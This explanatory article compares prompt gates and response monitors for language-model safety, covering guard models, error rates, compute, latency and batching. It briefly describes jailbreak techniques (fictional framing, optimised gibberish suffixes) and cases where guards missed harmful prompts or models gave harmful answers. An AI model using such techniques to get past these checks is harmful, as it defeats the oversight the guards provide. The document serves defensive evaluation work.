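# Prompt moderation and response moderation: what each costs and what each detects

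## What do prompt moderation and response moderation check?

Prompt moderation checks the text a user sends to a large language model, and response moderation checks the text the model writes back. Both use a filter, separate from the model, to look for harmful content such as instructions for a weapon or a plan for a fraud. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but the training does not always work, so many services add such a filter.

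The main model is the language model that answers the user. The filter is usually a guard model, a classifier that judges prompts, responses or both against a safety policy (a written list of what the service allows and forbids). *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S, 2026) says that most production systems now have guards for both prompts and responses, but it gives no count.

Much of the work on guards responds to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to make a model produce content it was trained to refuse. *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) surveys the techniques. Some attackers wrap a harmful question in a made-up scenario. Others append a near-gibberish string that a search algorithm has tuned until the model complies.

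### The path of one request

*Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks how to get into a neighbour's Wi-Fi without the password. Before a model processes the question, the service splits it into perhaps fifteen tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model takes as input and produces as output.

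*On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Serving Systems* (2025) divides what happens next into scheduling, prefill and decode. Scheduling is the wait for a free slot on the hardware. In prefill, the main model processes all the prompt tokens in parallel and produces the first token of its answer. In decode, it generates the remaining tokens one at a time, using each new token as input for the next, until it produces a special token that marks the end.

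Every token depends on all the tokens before it. To avoid rereading the entire conversation at each decode step, real systems use a key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the tokens that the model has already processed. According to *InferScale* (2026), prefill fills the cache for the prompt, and each decode step reads the cache and adds one entry. *PrefixBench-H100* (2026) reports that the speed of arithmetic limits prefill, while the speed of reading from memory limits decode. A long prompt therefore mostly delays the first word, while a long answer mostly adds time during decode.

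Chat services commonly stream the answer, sending each token to the user's screen as soon as the model produces it. Streaming hides much of the wait, but the user starts reading the answer before any person or program could have checked all of it.

A guard can sit at three points along this path. A prompt gate checks the prompt once, before the service releases any of the response. If it flags the Wi-Fi question, the user gets a stock refusal instead of the main model's answer. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a guard for use only as a prompt gate.

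A post-hoc check judges the complete response once, after decoding ends, so it can use the whole exchange. However, the service must either stream the answer, in which case the user reads it before it is checked, or withhold it until the check finishes, in which case the user sees nothing during the entire generation.

A response monitor avoids that choice by judging the response repeatedly while the main model is still writing. Lenin and colleagues' guard gives a harm score at every token. ResponseGuard, from *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026), runs again at each sentence boundary. When the score crosses a threshold, the service can cut the stream, replace the rest with a refusal, or let the answer finish and send it to a reviewer. This repetition is the main reason a monitor usually costs more than a gate.

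### Two questions and four combinations

Prompt moderation checks whether the user is requesting something harmful, while response moderation checks whether the main model has written something harmful. These are different judgements, and all four combinations of yes and no occur.

Mishra and colleagues gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open-weight models (models whose parameters anyone can download) and used another language model to label each of the 41,944 usable answers as harmful or harmless. The prompts already had labels from their source datasets. The counts below are estimates calculated from the paper's totals. The Python example comes from *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), the tiger example from *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), and the arson example from Lenin and colleagues.

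| Prompt | Response | Example | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | Harmless | A programmer asks how to kill a Python process and gets the command | about 19,700 |
| Harmful | Harmless | A user asks for arson techniques and the model refuses | about 20,700 |
| Harmless | Harmful | A user asks how to buy a tiger and the model suggests stealing one from a zoo | fewer than 100 |
| Harmful | Harmful | The Wi-Fi question, with step-by-step instructions in reply | about 1,500 |

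The prompt label and response label agree on 50.46% of the pairs. Nearly all of the disagreements are in the second row, where a harmful prompt gets a harmless answer. Mishra and colleagues find that at least 93% of the answers to prompts labeled malicious were safe. A gate that flags such a prompt and a response check that passes its safe answer are both correct.

Mishra and colleagues argue that when a gate blocks such a prompt, people lose help they should have received, and sometimes they do. For example, a model can respond to a request about arson by explaining how investigators study fires, and a gate would prevent that response. But if the main model was going to refuse anyway, the user gets a refusal either way, and the gate saves the main model from generating one. The labels in this corpus do not separate refusals from useful answers, so we can't use it to determine how often each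 happens.

The mix of prompts is another reason to treat the 50% figure with care. Of the 3,178 prompts labeled malicious, 2,658 come from collections of prompt injections, which are texts that try to override a model's instructions. Only 520 come from a collection of plainly harmful requests. A model that ignores an injection and continues its task gives a harmless answer, but this is different from refusing to explain how to burn down a building. The gap between the two labels is real, but this mix probably makes it look wider than it is for harmful requests alone.

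How often a harmless prompt gets a harmful answer also depends on the data, though the case looks negligible in the table. Inan and colleagues had specialists label 13,997 prompts and their responses, and the totals show 6,769 unsafe prompts and 7,447 unsafe responses. At least 678 pairs, about 5%, must therefore combine a safe prompt with an unsafe response. Inan and colleagues deliberately generated a mix of cooperative and refusing responses, so 5% is not an estimate for a live service either. Lenin and colleagues describe a possible case in which someone asks an ordinary question about how toxic a pesticide is, and several paragraphs in, the answer turns into a synthesis route. Prompt moderation could not catch this because the prompt contains nothing to flag.

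A successful jailbreak belongs in the last row, though it can look like the same thing. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues, 2026) shows a prompt that asked for a fake news story designed to cause panic. A version of Llama Guard classified the prompt as safe, and the main model supplied the plan. The harm was in the prompt, so a better gate could have caught it, which is not true of the pesticide question.

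Different main models also respond differently to the same prompt, and the prompt label cannot reflect that. In the corpus of Mishra and colleagues, 509 prompts drew a harmful answer from at least one of the seven models. Of these, 159 drew a harmful answer from exactly one model, and only 18 did so from all seven.

Written policies treat prompts and responses differently. In Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the prompt policy covers queries that raise potentially harmful topics or try to elicit unsafe answers, while the response policy covers content that delivers harmful information or advice. The "jailbreak" category applies only to prompts, because responses are judged by the harm in the text, whatever trick produced it. Lenin and colleagues likewise count a response as unsafe if it opens by declining but then gives the procedure anyway.

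A response check should still consider the prompt, because whether "Sure, here is the recipe" is harmful depends on what the user asked for. Many response guards are therefore exchange classifiers, which judge the response together with the prompt it answers. *SentGuard* (2026) gives its guard the user's query but instructs the guard to judge only the response, which may be incomplete.

### How to count a guard's errors

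A guard can be wrong in two ways. It can flag a harmless item (a false positive) or pass a harmful one (a false negative). Mishra and colleagues fine-tuned Llama Guard 3, an 8-billion-parameter descendant of the original Llama Guard, on part of their corpus and tested it on 6,998 other pairs, with both prompt and response as input. The rates they published correspond to roughly these counts:

| | Guard flags it | Guard passes it | Total |
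|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful response | 218 | 31 | 249 |
| Harmless response | 73 | 6,676 | 6,749 |

The usual measures are ratios of these cells.

- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the guard flags: 73 / 6,749, or 1.1%.
- The false negative rate is the share of harmful items that it passes: 31 / 249, or 12.4%.
- Recall is the share of harmful items that it flags: 218 / 249, or 87.6%. Recall and the false negative rate always add up to 100%.
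- Precision is the share of flagged items that really are harmful: 218 / 291, or 74.9%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R). Here it is 0.807. Papers often multiply it by 100.

One flag in four is wrong, even though the guard's false positive rate is only 1.1%. Harmless responses outnumber harmful ones by 27 to 1, so flagging even a small share of them produces many false positives relative to the number of true positives. If half of the pairs had been harmful, the guard would have had a precision of about 99% with the same two error rates.

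F1 has the same dependence, so F1 scores from different test sets are hard to compare. Lenin and colleagues report their guard's error rates on XSTest-Response, a set of answers to harmless prompts that sound dangerous and to their harmful counterparts. The guard wrongly flags 5.4% of the safe answers and misses 6.4% of the unsafe ones. Only 17.5% of the answers are unsafe, and the F1 is about 85. With the same error rates on an evenly split set, it would be about 94. Harmful content is likely to be much rarer in real traffic than in either set, so precision would be lower still.

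The label the guard has to match matters just as much. When Mishra and colleagues withheld the response from the same fine-tuned Llama Guard, recall hardly moved, at 85.1%, but precision fell to 7.1%. The guard flagged roughly 2,800 harmless interactions to catch 212 harmful ones. This result doesn't show that prompt guards are useless, because this guard was trained on prompts and responses together and was tested on predicting what the main model would write, which is not a prompt gate's task. Four other classifiers in the same test reached 46% to 49% precision from the prompt alone. Mishra and colleagues did not train any classifier on prompts only.

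The labels used to score guards are not very reliable. Three people labelled each item in the WildGuard test set, and Rao and colleagues report their agreement as Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.72 for whether the model had refused, but only 0.55 for whether the prompt was harmful and 0.50 for whether the response was harmful. Small differences in F1 between guards therefore deserve little weight.

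When a response is streamed, the timing of the monitor's verdict also matters. A monitor can flag an opening that would have continued harmlessly, or correctly flag a response only after the user has read the harmful part. A single verdict per response doesn't capture either problem. Some recent papers at least report prompt and response errors separately. For example, *PGuard* (2026), which introduces a streaming guard for models that handle images as well as text, lists wrongly intercepted harmless queries and wrongly intercepted harmless responses in separate columns.

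### From one guard for both sides to guards for one side

Before guard models, developers who wanted a filter had to use one from social media. Tools such as Google's Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service scored text for toxicity or a fixed list of harms. Inan and colleagues, at Meta, objected that these tools did not distinguish the user's text from the assistant's, although users mostly ask for things and assistants mostly provide them.

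Llama Guard, released in December 2023, was a language model of 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned to read a policy and a conversation and write either "safe" or "unsafe" followed by the categories violated. The same model and the same taxonomy of six harms were used for both prompts and responses. Developers switched from checking prompts to checking responses by changing the instruction to refer to the assistant's messages instead of the user's.

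WildGuard, released by the Allen Institute for AI in June 2024, added a third task, deciding whether the response is a refusal. Harm labels alone can't identify refusals. In the Python question, an explanation of how to kill the process and a refusal to discuss violence are both harmless, but only the explanation helps the user. Rao and colleagues also tested WildGuard as a live filter on a model that complied with 79.8% of 2,000 harmful jailbreak prompts. With WildGuard checking both prompts and responses, compliance fell to 2.4%, and refusals of 250 harmless prompts rose from zero to one (0.4%). They did not report how much of the improvement came from checking prompts and how much from checking responses.

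These guards could check a response only once it was finished. In 2025, Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers included a guard that scores a response token by token and can stop it midway, but the company did not release the weights. Qwen Team published an open alternative in October 2025 with two variants. One writes a verdict on a whole prompt or response, and the other adds a small layer that scores a response as it streams.

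In 2026 several groups built guards that check only prompts or only responses. *HaloGuard 1.0* covered prompts, and its successor covered responses under the same 46 policies. The argument for ResponseGuard is that harm in a response is usually explicit, while judging a prompt may require reasoning about subtle intent.

It is less clear whether specialising makes a guard more accurate. When Rao and colleagues trained a separate model for each task on the same data, the average F1 for response harm on public benchmarks was 76.4, compared with 82.4 for a model trained on all three tasks together. Separate training made almost no difference for prompt harm. HaloGuard 2.0 does match the response score of Qwen Team's general guard, 83.6 on six benchmarks, with a fifth of the parameters. But its developers chose its thresholds on those benchmarks and built part of its training data from its mistakes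 on them, so the comparison favours it.

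## Why does one check of the prompt cost less than monitoring every token?

A guard does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token it reads. The computation and time a check takes therefore depend on how many tokens the guard reads, how often it rereads them, and whether it can read many at once. A prompt gate reads only the prompt, once, with its tokens processed in parallel. A response monitor must also read the response, and it can't read a token until the main model has produced it.

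The worked example throughout this section uses round numbers for illustration. Each measured figure appears with its source.

### Counting the operations

The usual rule is that a model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes. *CWM* (2025), a report on a code-generating model, explains that each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses the same rule and counts attention separately.

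Attention is the step in which a model compares each token with the tokens before it, and the computation it requires per token grows with the length of the text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) estimates this computation at about 2 × layers × text length × layer width operations per token. The streaming guard from Lenin and colleagues has 24 layers of width 1,024, of which only six use ordinary attention. Even if all 24 did, attention would add only about 49 million operations per token for a 1,000-token text. That is 3% of the 1.6 billion operations that the two-operations rule gives for a guard with 0.8 billion parameters. The formulas below leave attention out, which is fine for short chats but not for very long prompts.

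Let the guard have g parameters, the prompt P tokens and the response R tokens.

A prompt gate processes the prompt's P tokens in one parallel pass, which takes 2gP operations. A generative classifier such as Llama Guard then needs a few more steps to generate its verdict. The streaming guard from Qwen Team doesn't need those steps, because a small layer on top of the guard computes the verdict from the last token of the prompt.

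A post-hoc check reads the prompt and the complete response, also in one parallel pass, for 2g(P + R).

A cached monitor keeps a key-value cache, so it also processes each token only once, for a total compute of 2g(P + R). But it processes the prompt in one pass and then takes R separate steps, one per response token.

Some guards keep no cache, so they reprocess the prompt and the response so far at every check. If such a guard runs after every k tokens of the response, it makes n = R/k calls. Call j processes the prompt and the first jk tokens of the response, so the calls process nP + k(1 + 2 + ... + n) tokens in total. The sum in brackets equals n(n + 1)/2, and kn equals R, so the total is nP + R(n + 1)/2 tokens, at 2g operations each.

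Here is what the formulas give for a guard with 0.8 billion parameters, a 500-token prompt and a 500-token response:

| Check | Tokens the guard reads | Passes | Operations (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt gate | 500 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Post-hoc check | 1,000 | 1 | 1.6 |
| Cached monitor | 1,000 | 1 for the prompt, then 500 | 1.6 |
| Rereading every 50 tokens | 7,750 | 10 | 12.4 |
| Rereading at every token | 375,250 | 500 | about 600 |

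The factor of two between the gate and the cached monitor comes from assuming that the prompt and response are the same length. In general, the ratio is 1 + R/P, where R is the number of response tokens and P is the number of prompt tokens. It would be about 34 for the fifteen-token Wi-Fi question with a 500-token response, and it approaches one when the prompt is much longer than the response.

Scoring accounts for little of a monitor's computation, even though a monitor may produce hundreds of scores where a gate produces one. The token head that Lenin and colleagues use turns 1,024 numbers into two, which takes about 4,000 operations, while the rest of the guard needs 1.6 billion to process the token. By contrast, Lenin and colleagues point out that a generative classifier that produced a label at every response token would multiply its computation by the length of the label. With a five-token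 label, a 500-token response would require 2,500 extra decode steps.

If a guard rereads the response every k tokens, the number of response tokens it reads grows roughly with the square of the response length, R. A guard that checks every 32 tokens reads about 4,400 response tokens over a 512-token answer and about 16,900 over a 1,024-token answer, almost four times as many for twice the length. These counts exclude the prompt, which the guard also rereads at each check.

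Qwen Team ran this comparison with its own two guards. It cut responses into 32-token chunks and, after each chunk, sent everything written so far to the generative version. The streaming version read each token once. Its processing time grew almost linearly with response length, while the generative version's grew faster. Part of this gap comes from the set-up, though. A generative guard that kept its cache between calls would need to read only the new chunk and the closing instructions before writing its verdict.

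Running fewer checks also reduces computation. *SentGuard*, which checks at sentence boundaries, makes 16 calls for an average response of 160 tokens. Each call takes about 36 milliseconds, so the guard runs for about 576 milliseconds per response, compared with 36 for a single check at the end. The service can run most of those calls while the main model is generating, so the user barely notices them, but it still has to provide the hardware for all 16.

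A service can check the prompt and monitor the response without processing the prompt twice. Qwen Team's streaming guard has one small output layer for prompts and another for responses, both attached to the same underlying model. The guard processes the prompt, classifies it, and, if the conversation goes ahead, continues from there to the response. In the worked example, this takes 1.6 trillion operations, compared with 2.4 trillion for two separate guards of the same size.

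### Why a token costs more when it arrives alone

The post-hoc check and the cached monitor perform the same 1.6 trillion operations, but the monitor can occupy a processor for much longer. A processor has to fetch the model's parameters from memory before it can do any arithmetic with them. In a single pass over a 500-token prompt, it uses each parameter it fetches for all 500 tokens. To process one new response token, it has to fetch all the parameters again.

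*Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) expresses this as a simple formula, in which the time for one step is the larger of the time to read the parameters from memory and the time to do the arithmetic. The formula assumes that the two overlap and that the text is short enough to ignore attention.

We can try it on a real chip. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026) lists a laptop graphics processor, the RTX 3070, that reads 256 gigabytes a second and performs at most 20.3 trillion operations a second. At two bytes per parameter, the example guard takes up 1.6 gigabytes. Reading it once takes about 6 milliseconds, and the arithmetic for one token takes less than 0.1 milliseconds. With one conversation at a time, the formula gives these times:

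| Check | Operations (trillions) | Processor time |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt gate | 0.8 | 0.04 seconds |
| Post-hoc check | 1.6 | 0.08 seconds |
| Cached monitor | 1.6 | 3.2 seconds |
| Rereading every 50 tokens | 12.4 | 0.6 seconds |
| Rereading at every token | about 600 | 30 seconds |

The cached monitor takes 80 times as long as the gate, although it performs only twice as many operations. It also takes longer than the guard that rereads everything every 50 tokens, which performs almost eight times as many operations as the cached monitor. The rereading guard works in ten large passes and processes many tokens per trip to memory, while the cached monitor makes 500 trips for one token each. Counting operations alone can therefore rank these two designs in the wrong order.

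These times assume the chip's peak speeds, and real systems fall short of both peaks. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* measured models that handle images and text on small devices, and found that decoding takes about ten times as long per token as prefill, much less than 80 times. It also found that average power stayed constant from input to input. The processor's memory system stays busy during decode even while its arithmetic units are idle, so the longer time also means more energy.

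The imbalance also occurs on larger devices. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) estimates that decode for a single conversation performs only one or two operations per byte fetched, so the chip runs at a small fraction of its peak compute rate. Qwen Team built its guards on the Qwen3 model family, for which *FengHuang* (2025) reports that decode moves roughly 100 times as much data per operation as prefill.

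All of this also applies to a monitor with a token head. Although it writes nothing, it receives the response one token at a time, so the hardware processes each step just like a decode step.

Lenin and colleagues measured such a monitor on an H100, a data-centre processor. With one conversation, each step took 22.2 milliseconds, so 500 response tokens would occupy the chip for about 11 seconds. They attribute most of that time to kernel-launch overhead, the delay in starting the many small programs that make up one step. Memory traffic can't be the main cause, because even the laptop processor above could read the same guard in about 6 milliseconds. Lenin and colleagues expect that recording the sequence of launches once and replaying it would cut the time substantially, but they didn't test this. Even then, an unbatched monitor would still spend time reading the guard from memory at every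 step.

A cached monitor also occupies memory for longer, because it must keep a separate cache for each conversation until the response ends, while a gate can discard its intermediate results as soon as it has classified the prompt. Suppose the example guard has 24 ordinary attention layers and stores two vectors of 1,024 numbers per layer for every token, at two bytes a number. Each token then adds about 98 kilobytes, and a 1,000-token exchange takes 98 megabytes. With 64 conversations open, the caches fill about 6.3 gigabytes, four times the size of the guard.

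A guard can be designed so that its time per token grows less as the response gets longer. In the guard from Lenin and colleagues, 18 of the 24 layers carry a fixed-size summary from token to token, and only the other six keep a growing cache. Each step took between 22.2 and 22.8 milliseconds, whether the guard was 128 or 1,024 tokens into the response.

A prompt check also has its whole input from the start, so it can run as fast as the hardware allows. If the main model writes 40 tokens a second, a 500-token response takes 12.5 seconds, and the monitor has to stay available the whole time. A faster monitor would finish each step sooner, then wait for the next token.

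Prefill and decode also suit different machines. *HyPAIC* (2026) notes that data centres commonly run them on separate nodes because their demands differ so much. Checking the prompt once is nearly all prefill, while monitoring every token takes a little prefill and then a long run of decode-like steps.

### How batching recovers much of the loss

A busy service handles many conversations at once, so it can collect the newest token from each response and run them all through the guard together (batching). The processor then fetches each parameter once for the whole group.

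Erdil's formula gives the batch size at which reading the parameters takes as long as the arithmetic. Up to this size, adding tokens to the batch reduces the processor time per token, because more tokens share each read of the parameters. Beyond it, a larger batch makes each step longer without reducing the time per token. On the laptop processor, with two bytes per parameter, this batch size is about 79 conversations. A monitor that serves 79 responses together would use about 0.08 seconds of processor time per exchange, the same as a post-hoc check and twice as much as the gate.

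A prompt's tokens can be processed together as a batch, so a 500-token prompt from one user lets the processor reuse each parameter 500 times. A monitor that checks each token as it is generated needs hundreds of simultaneous users for similar reuse.

The measurements support most of this. When Lenin and colleagues went from one conversation to 64, the time per step rose only from 22.2 to 23.7 milliseconds. The chip's time per response token fell to 0.37 milliseconds, a sixtieth of what it had been, or about 0.19 seconds for a 500-token response. Throughput could probably rise further, because at 2,705 tokens a second the guard performs about 4.3 trillion operations a second by the two-operations rule. That is only a fifth of the laptop processor's peak, and this chip is far more powerful.

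Conversations in a batch share the parameters, but each needs its own cache, which limits how much batching helps. In the example with 64 conversations and ordinary attention, the processor performs about 102 billion operations per step. If it fetched only the parameters, it would perform 64 operations per byte fetched. By the end of the exchange, it must also fetch 6.3 gigabytes of caches, which lowers the figure to about 13.

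A case from live serving work gives a similar figure. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) examines a model that decodes for 64 conversations at once on an H20, another data-centre processor, and reports about 11 operations per byte. The chip would need 74 to keep its arithmetic units fully busy, so even when it reads memory at 80% of its top speed, it does arithmetic at only 12% of its peak. The model is different, so the closeness of 11 and 13 is partly luck, but the case shows that a batch of 64 can still leave a chip short of data. *SPAD* (2025) finds that decode starts to depend on arithmetic speed at large batch sizes, such as 256.

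A small service may never have 64 responses in progress at once. The higher, unbatched figures are then more accurate, though the service also has less traffic to moderate.

The gate's advantage is also limited when prompts are short. According to *SPAD*, prefill of texts around 64 tokens long starts to depend on memory speed because the processor gets little reuse out of each fetch. *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) reports that prefill of an 8-billion-parameter model didn't fully use the chip when batches were small. Most guards are that size or smaller, and many prompts are short. On the laptop processor, a gate would take about 6 milliseconds to check the fifteen-token Wi-Fi question, nearly all of it on memory traffic. A prompt five times as long would take the same time. Gates therefore also benefit from batching, but they need fewer users for it.

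A monitor can also batch tokens within a single response. If it keeps its cache and reads the response in blocks of 50 tokens, it still performs only 1.6 trillion operations, but in ten passes after the prompt instead of 500. On the laptop processor, this would cut the time for a single conversation from 3.2 seconds to about 0.1. However, the model can generate up to 50 tokens before the monitor checks them.

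### What a blocked request saves

Checking the prompt takes compute, but it also saves compute when it blocks a request before the main model starts. The main model, which is usually far larger than the guard model, then does no work on that request.

Let M be the number of active parameters in the main model, meaning those it uses for any one token, since some large models use only part of the network at a time. By the same rule as before, the main model spends 2M(P + R) operations on an exchange. With M = 100 billion and 500 tokens in both the prompt and the response, that is 200 trillion operations. The gate's 0.8 trillion is 0.4% of this, and the cached monitor's 1.6 trillion is 0.8%. Rereading every 50 tokens adds about 6%, while rereading at every token takes three times as many operations as the main model.

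The gate runs on every request but saves the main model's computation only on those it blocks. To break even, it must rightly block a share of requests equal to gP / (M(P + R)), which is 0.4% here. Wrongly blocking a request also saves computation, but that shouldn't count as a benefit because the service has failed to do what the user asked.

This assumes that the gate finishes before the main model starts, which makes every user wait. A service can avoid the wait by running the gate alongside the main model's prefill. A block then saves only the decode, which is 2MR operations (100 trillion), and the break-even share rises to gP / (MR), or 0.8%.

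Both thresholds depend on the main model writing a full 500-token answer to the blocked request. If it would have refused in 50 tokens instead, the gate has much less to save. The size of the guard matters at least as much. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, report that using Claude 3.5 Haiku as a filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet raises inference costs by about 25%. The table shows the break-even share for the small guard and for one a quarter the size of the main model, again as illustrative arithmetic:

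| Guard | Answer the block prevents | Gate runs first | Gate runs alongside prefill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion parameters | 500 tokens | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 0.8 billion parameters | 50-token refusal | 0.7% | 8% |
| 25 billion parameters | 500 tokens | 12.5% | 25% |
| 25 billion parameters | 50-token refusal | 23% | never |

In the last cell, the gate costs more than the decode it prevents, so it would lose computation even if it blocked every request.

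Another correction lowers the thresholds. The table counts every operation equally, but a block mostly saves decode, which uses the hardware less efficiently. If each decoded token required ten times the resources of a prefilled one in the main model, roughly the ratio from the tests on small devices, the thresholds in the first row would fall to about 0.07% and 0.08%. Large services batch requests to their main models heavily, so their true thresholds probably lie between these figures and those in the table.

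Cunningham and colleagues assume that harmful inputs are a negligible fraction of production traffic. If they are right, most gates on general-purpose services use more compute than they save by blocking requests. The extra compute is small if the gate is small. A gate with 0.8 billion parameters that correctly blocked one request in a thousand would use 0.8 trillion operations per request and save an average of 0.2 trillion. The net increase would be 0.3% of what the main model uses.

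A response monitor can also save computation by stopping a harmful answer partway through. On the harmful responses in WildGuard's test set, *SentGuard* raised a flag after only about 5% of the tokens, and stopping there would have saved an average of 451 tokens per response. On BeaverTails, where answers are much shorter, it raised a flag after 27% and would have saved 64 tokens. At 0.2 trillion operations per token, saving 451 tokens spares the example's main model about 90 trillion operations. The cached monitor uses 1.6 trillion operations per exchange, so at that saving it would break even if it correctly stopped about 1.8% of all responses.

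The monitor's threshold is over four times the gate's, and the monitor has fewer chances to reach it because it saves work only when the main model starts to write something harmful. A gate can save work on any harmful prompt. In the corpus that Mishra and colleagues labelled, harmful prompts outnumbered harmful responses by roughly 14 to 1.

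## How much delay does each check add?

A check that uses a lot of computation may add no delay if it runs on one processor while the main model runs on another. A check that uses much less can still delay every request if the service has to wait for its result.

Users notice delays in how long the first word takes to appear and how long the last one does. The time to first token is the time between sending the prompt and receiving the first token of the answer. Microsoft calculates the time to last token by multiplying the average time between tokens by the number of tokens generated, then adding the time to first token.

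The examples below assume a main model that writes 40 tokens a second, or one every 25 milliseconds, and takes 200 milliseconds to produce its first token. These are round numbers for illustration.

### Running the gate before the main model or alongside it

Let G be the time the gate takes, and F the main model's time to first token without a gate. If the gate runs first (in series), the user gets the first token after G + F. If both start together (in parallel) and the service holds the answer until the gate finishes, the user gets the first token after G or F, whichever is longer.

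| Gate takes | First token, gate first | First token, gate alongside | Main model's wasted work if the gate blocks, running alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 ms | 240 ms | 200 ms | the first 40 ms of prefill |
| 600 ms | 800 ms | 600 ms | all of prefill and about 16 tokens |

A fast gate adds no delay when it runs alongside the main model. A slow gate still adds 400 milliseconds, and the main model spends that time writing an answer that the service may discard. The figure for the fast gate assumes that the serving software can cancel a prefill partway through. If it can't, blocking a prompt wastes the whole prefill, as in the break-even calculation above.

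In both arrangements, the gate delays the whole answer by a fixed amount. It doesn't change the gap between tokens, so a long answer is delayed no more than a short one.

OpenAI's toolkit for building agents (systems in which a model can use tools, such as a search engine) uses the parallel arrangement by default. OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the model may already have consumed tokens or run tools by the time the check fails. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends the serial arrangement when starting the main agent is too costly or risky. The risk can matter more than the cost, because discarding the agent's answer doesn't undo actions it has already taken, such as cancelling a customer's order.

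*Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha et al., 2026) puts the delay from language-model judges and cloud moderation services at about 250 to 900 milliseconds per request. Its own gate, a small classifier that runs locally, takes 37.6 milliseconds end to end. In the example above, running the check alongside the model would hide the local gate's delay, but the slower checks would still add 50 to 700 milliseconds.

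*Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a guard that writes a single token, "allow" or "block", so it spends nearly all its time processing its input (prefill). A fixed preamble makes up about 93% of that input. The guard reuses cached results for the preamble and processes only the new text. Across loads of 5 to 50 queries a second, the median call took 19 to 25 milliseconds and the 90th-percentile call took 57 to 61 milliseconds.

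These slow calls matter more for a monitor that makes the main model wait for each verdict. A gate makes one call per request, so about 10% of requests hit a slow one. If a monitor made 16 calls per response, each with the same independent chance of being slow, about 81% of responses would hit at least one slow call.

Only a separate guard can finish checking a prompt before the main model starts. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) notes that a classifier that reads the main model's internal activations can't screen a prompt before prefill, because prefill produces those activations. Such a classifier can also slow down prefill. *PGuard* reports that prefill is the main source of its guard's overhead. The main model processes prompt tokens in parallel, but a simple version of the guard updates its running summary one token at a time. PGuard therefore splits the prompt into chunks and computes the summaries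 within each chunk in parallel.

### Three schedules for checking a response

*SentGuard* compares a post-hoc check with two ways of scheduling a response monitor. A blocking monitor pauses the main model after every sentence chunk until it has checked that chunk. A buffered monitor checks each chunk while the main model writes the next one, and shows the user only chunks that have passed.

Suppose a response has N tokens in M chunks, the main model writes v tokens a second, and each guard call takes D seconds. Without a guard, decoding takes N/v seconds. With one, the total times are:

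- Post-hoc: N/v + D
- Blocking: N/v + MD
- Buffered: N/v + (M − 1)Δ + D, where Δ = max(0, D − N/(Mv))

An average chunk has N/M tokens, so the main model takes N/(Mv) to write one. If the guard call finishes within that time, Δ is zero, because the main model is still writing the next chunk. Otherwise, Δ is the call's duration minus N/(Mv). The last call always adds its full duration, D, because the main model has no later chunk to write while the guard runs.

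With SentGuard's averages above (160 tokens, 16 chunks and 36 milliseconds per call), the post-hoc check adds 36 milliseconds and the blocking monitor adds 576. The buffered monitor also adds 36 milliseconds, as long as it keeps pace with generation.

It would be easy to conclude that post-hoc and buffered checks are equally fast for the user, but these figures describe only when the last word arrives. At 40 tokens a second, counting from the start of decoding, the formulas imply the following times:

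| Schedule | First words visible | Last words visible |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.03 s | 4.00 s |
| Post-hoc, answer withheld until the verdict | 4.04 s | 4.04 s |
| Blocking | 0.29 s | 4.58 s |
| Buffered | 0.29 s | 4.04 s |

The buffered monitor's initial delay is 0.29 seconds, of which 0.25 seconds is spent filling the first chunk. Halving the length of that chunk would save 125 milliseconds, while doubling the guard's speed would save only 18 milliseconds.

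These estimates come from simulated replays rather than a live service, and the formula assumes every chunk is average. SentGuard splits text at commas as well as at the ends of sentences, so some chunks are only a word or two long. The main model can finish such a chunk before the guard has checked the previous one. The guard usually catches up during the next long chunk, so the last word isn't necessarily late, but a few words in the middle may be delayed. In a passage of code with few punctuation marks, the user has to wait for a very long chunk to end.

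### When does a guard keep pace?

The buffered monitor keeps pace if the main model takes at least 36 milliseconds to write ten tokens, which means a speed of at most 10 / 0.036, or about 278 tokens a second. At 160 tokens a second, a ten-token chunk takes 62.5 milliseconds, well over the 36 that a call needs. At 320, a chunk takes 31.25 milliseconds, so each of the first 15 calls adds 4.75 milliseconds of delay. The last call adds its full 36, for a total of about 107 milliseconds. SentGuard reports 102.5, and rounding in the 36-millisecond figure could explain the difference.

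The limit of 278 tokens a second applies to a guard that serves one response. At 40 tokens a second, each response needs a 36-millisecond call every 250 milliseconds, so a guard that handled one call at a time could keep up with six responses at once, but not seven. Batching raises that number but can make each call slower.

A guard that scores every token has much less time for each verdict. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) divides the guard's time per decision by the main model's time per token. If this ratio is below one, the guard finishes judging a token before the next one is ready. The paper's guards, trained to forecast whether a response is heading towards harm, ran on H100 processors alongside two versions of Llama 3. The version with 8 billion parameters took 9.8 milliseconds per token, and the version with 70 billion took 99.2.

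| Guard size | Time per decision | Ratio to the 8-billion model | Ratio to the 70-billion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 2.4 ms | 0.243 | 0.024 |
| 1 billion (Llama 3) | 3.2 ms | 0.330 | 0.033 |
| 3 billion | 6.0 ms | 0.616 | 0.061 |
| 8 billion | 9.5 ms | 0.969 | 0.096 |

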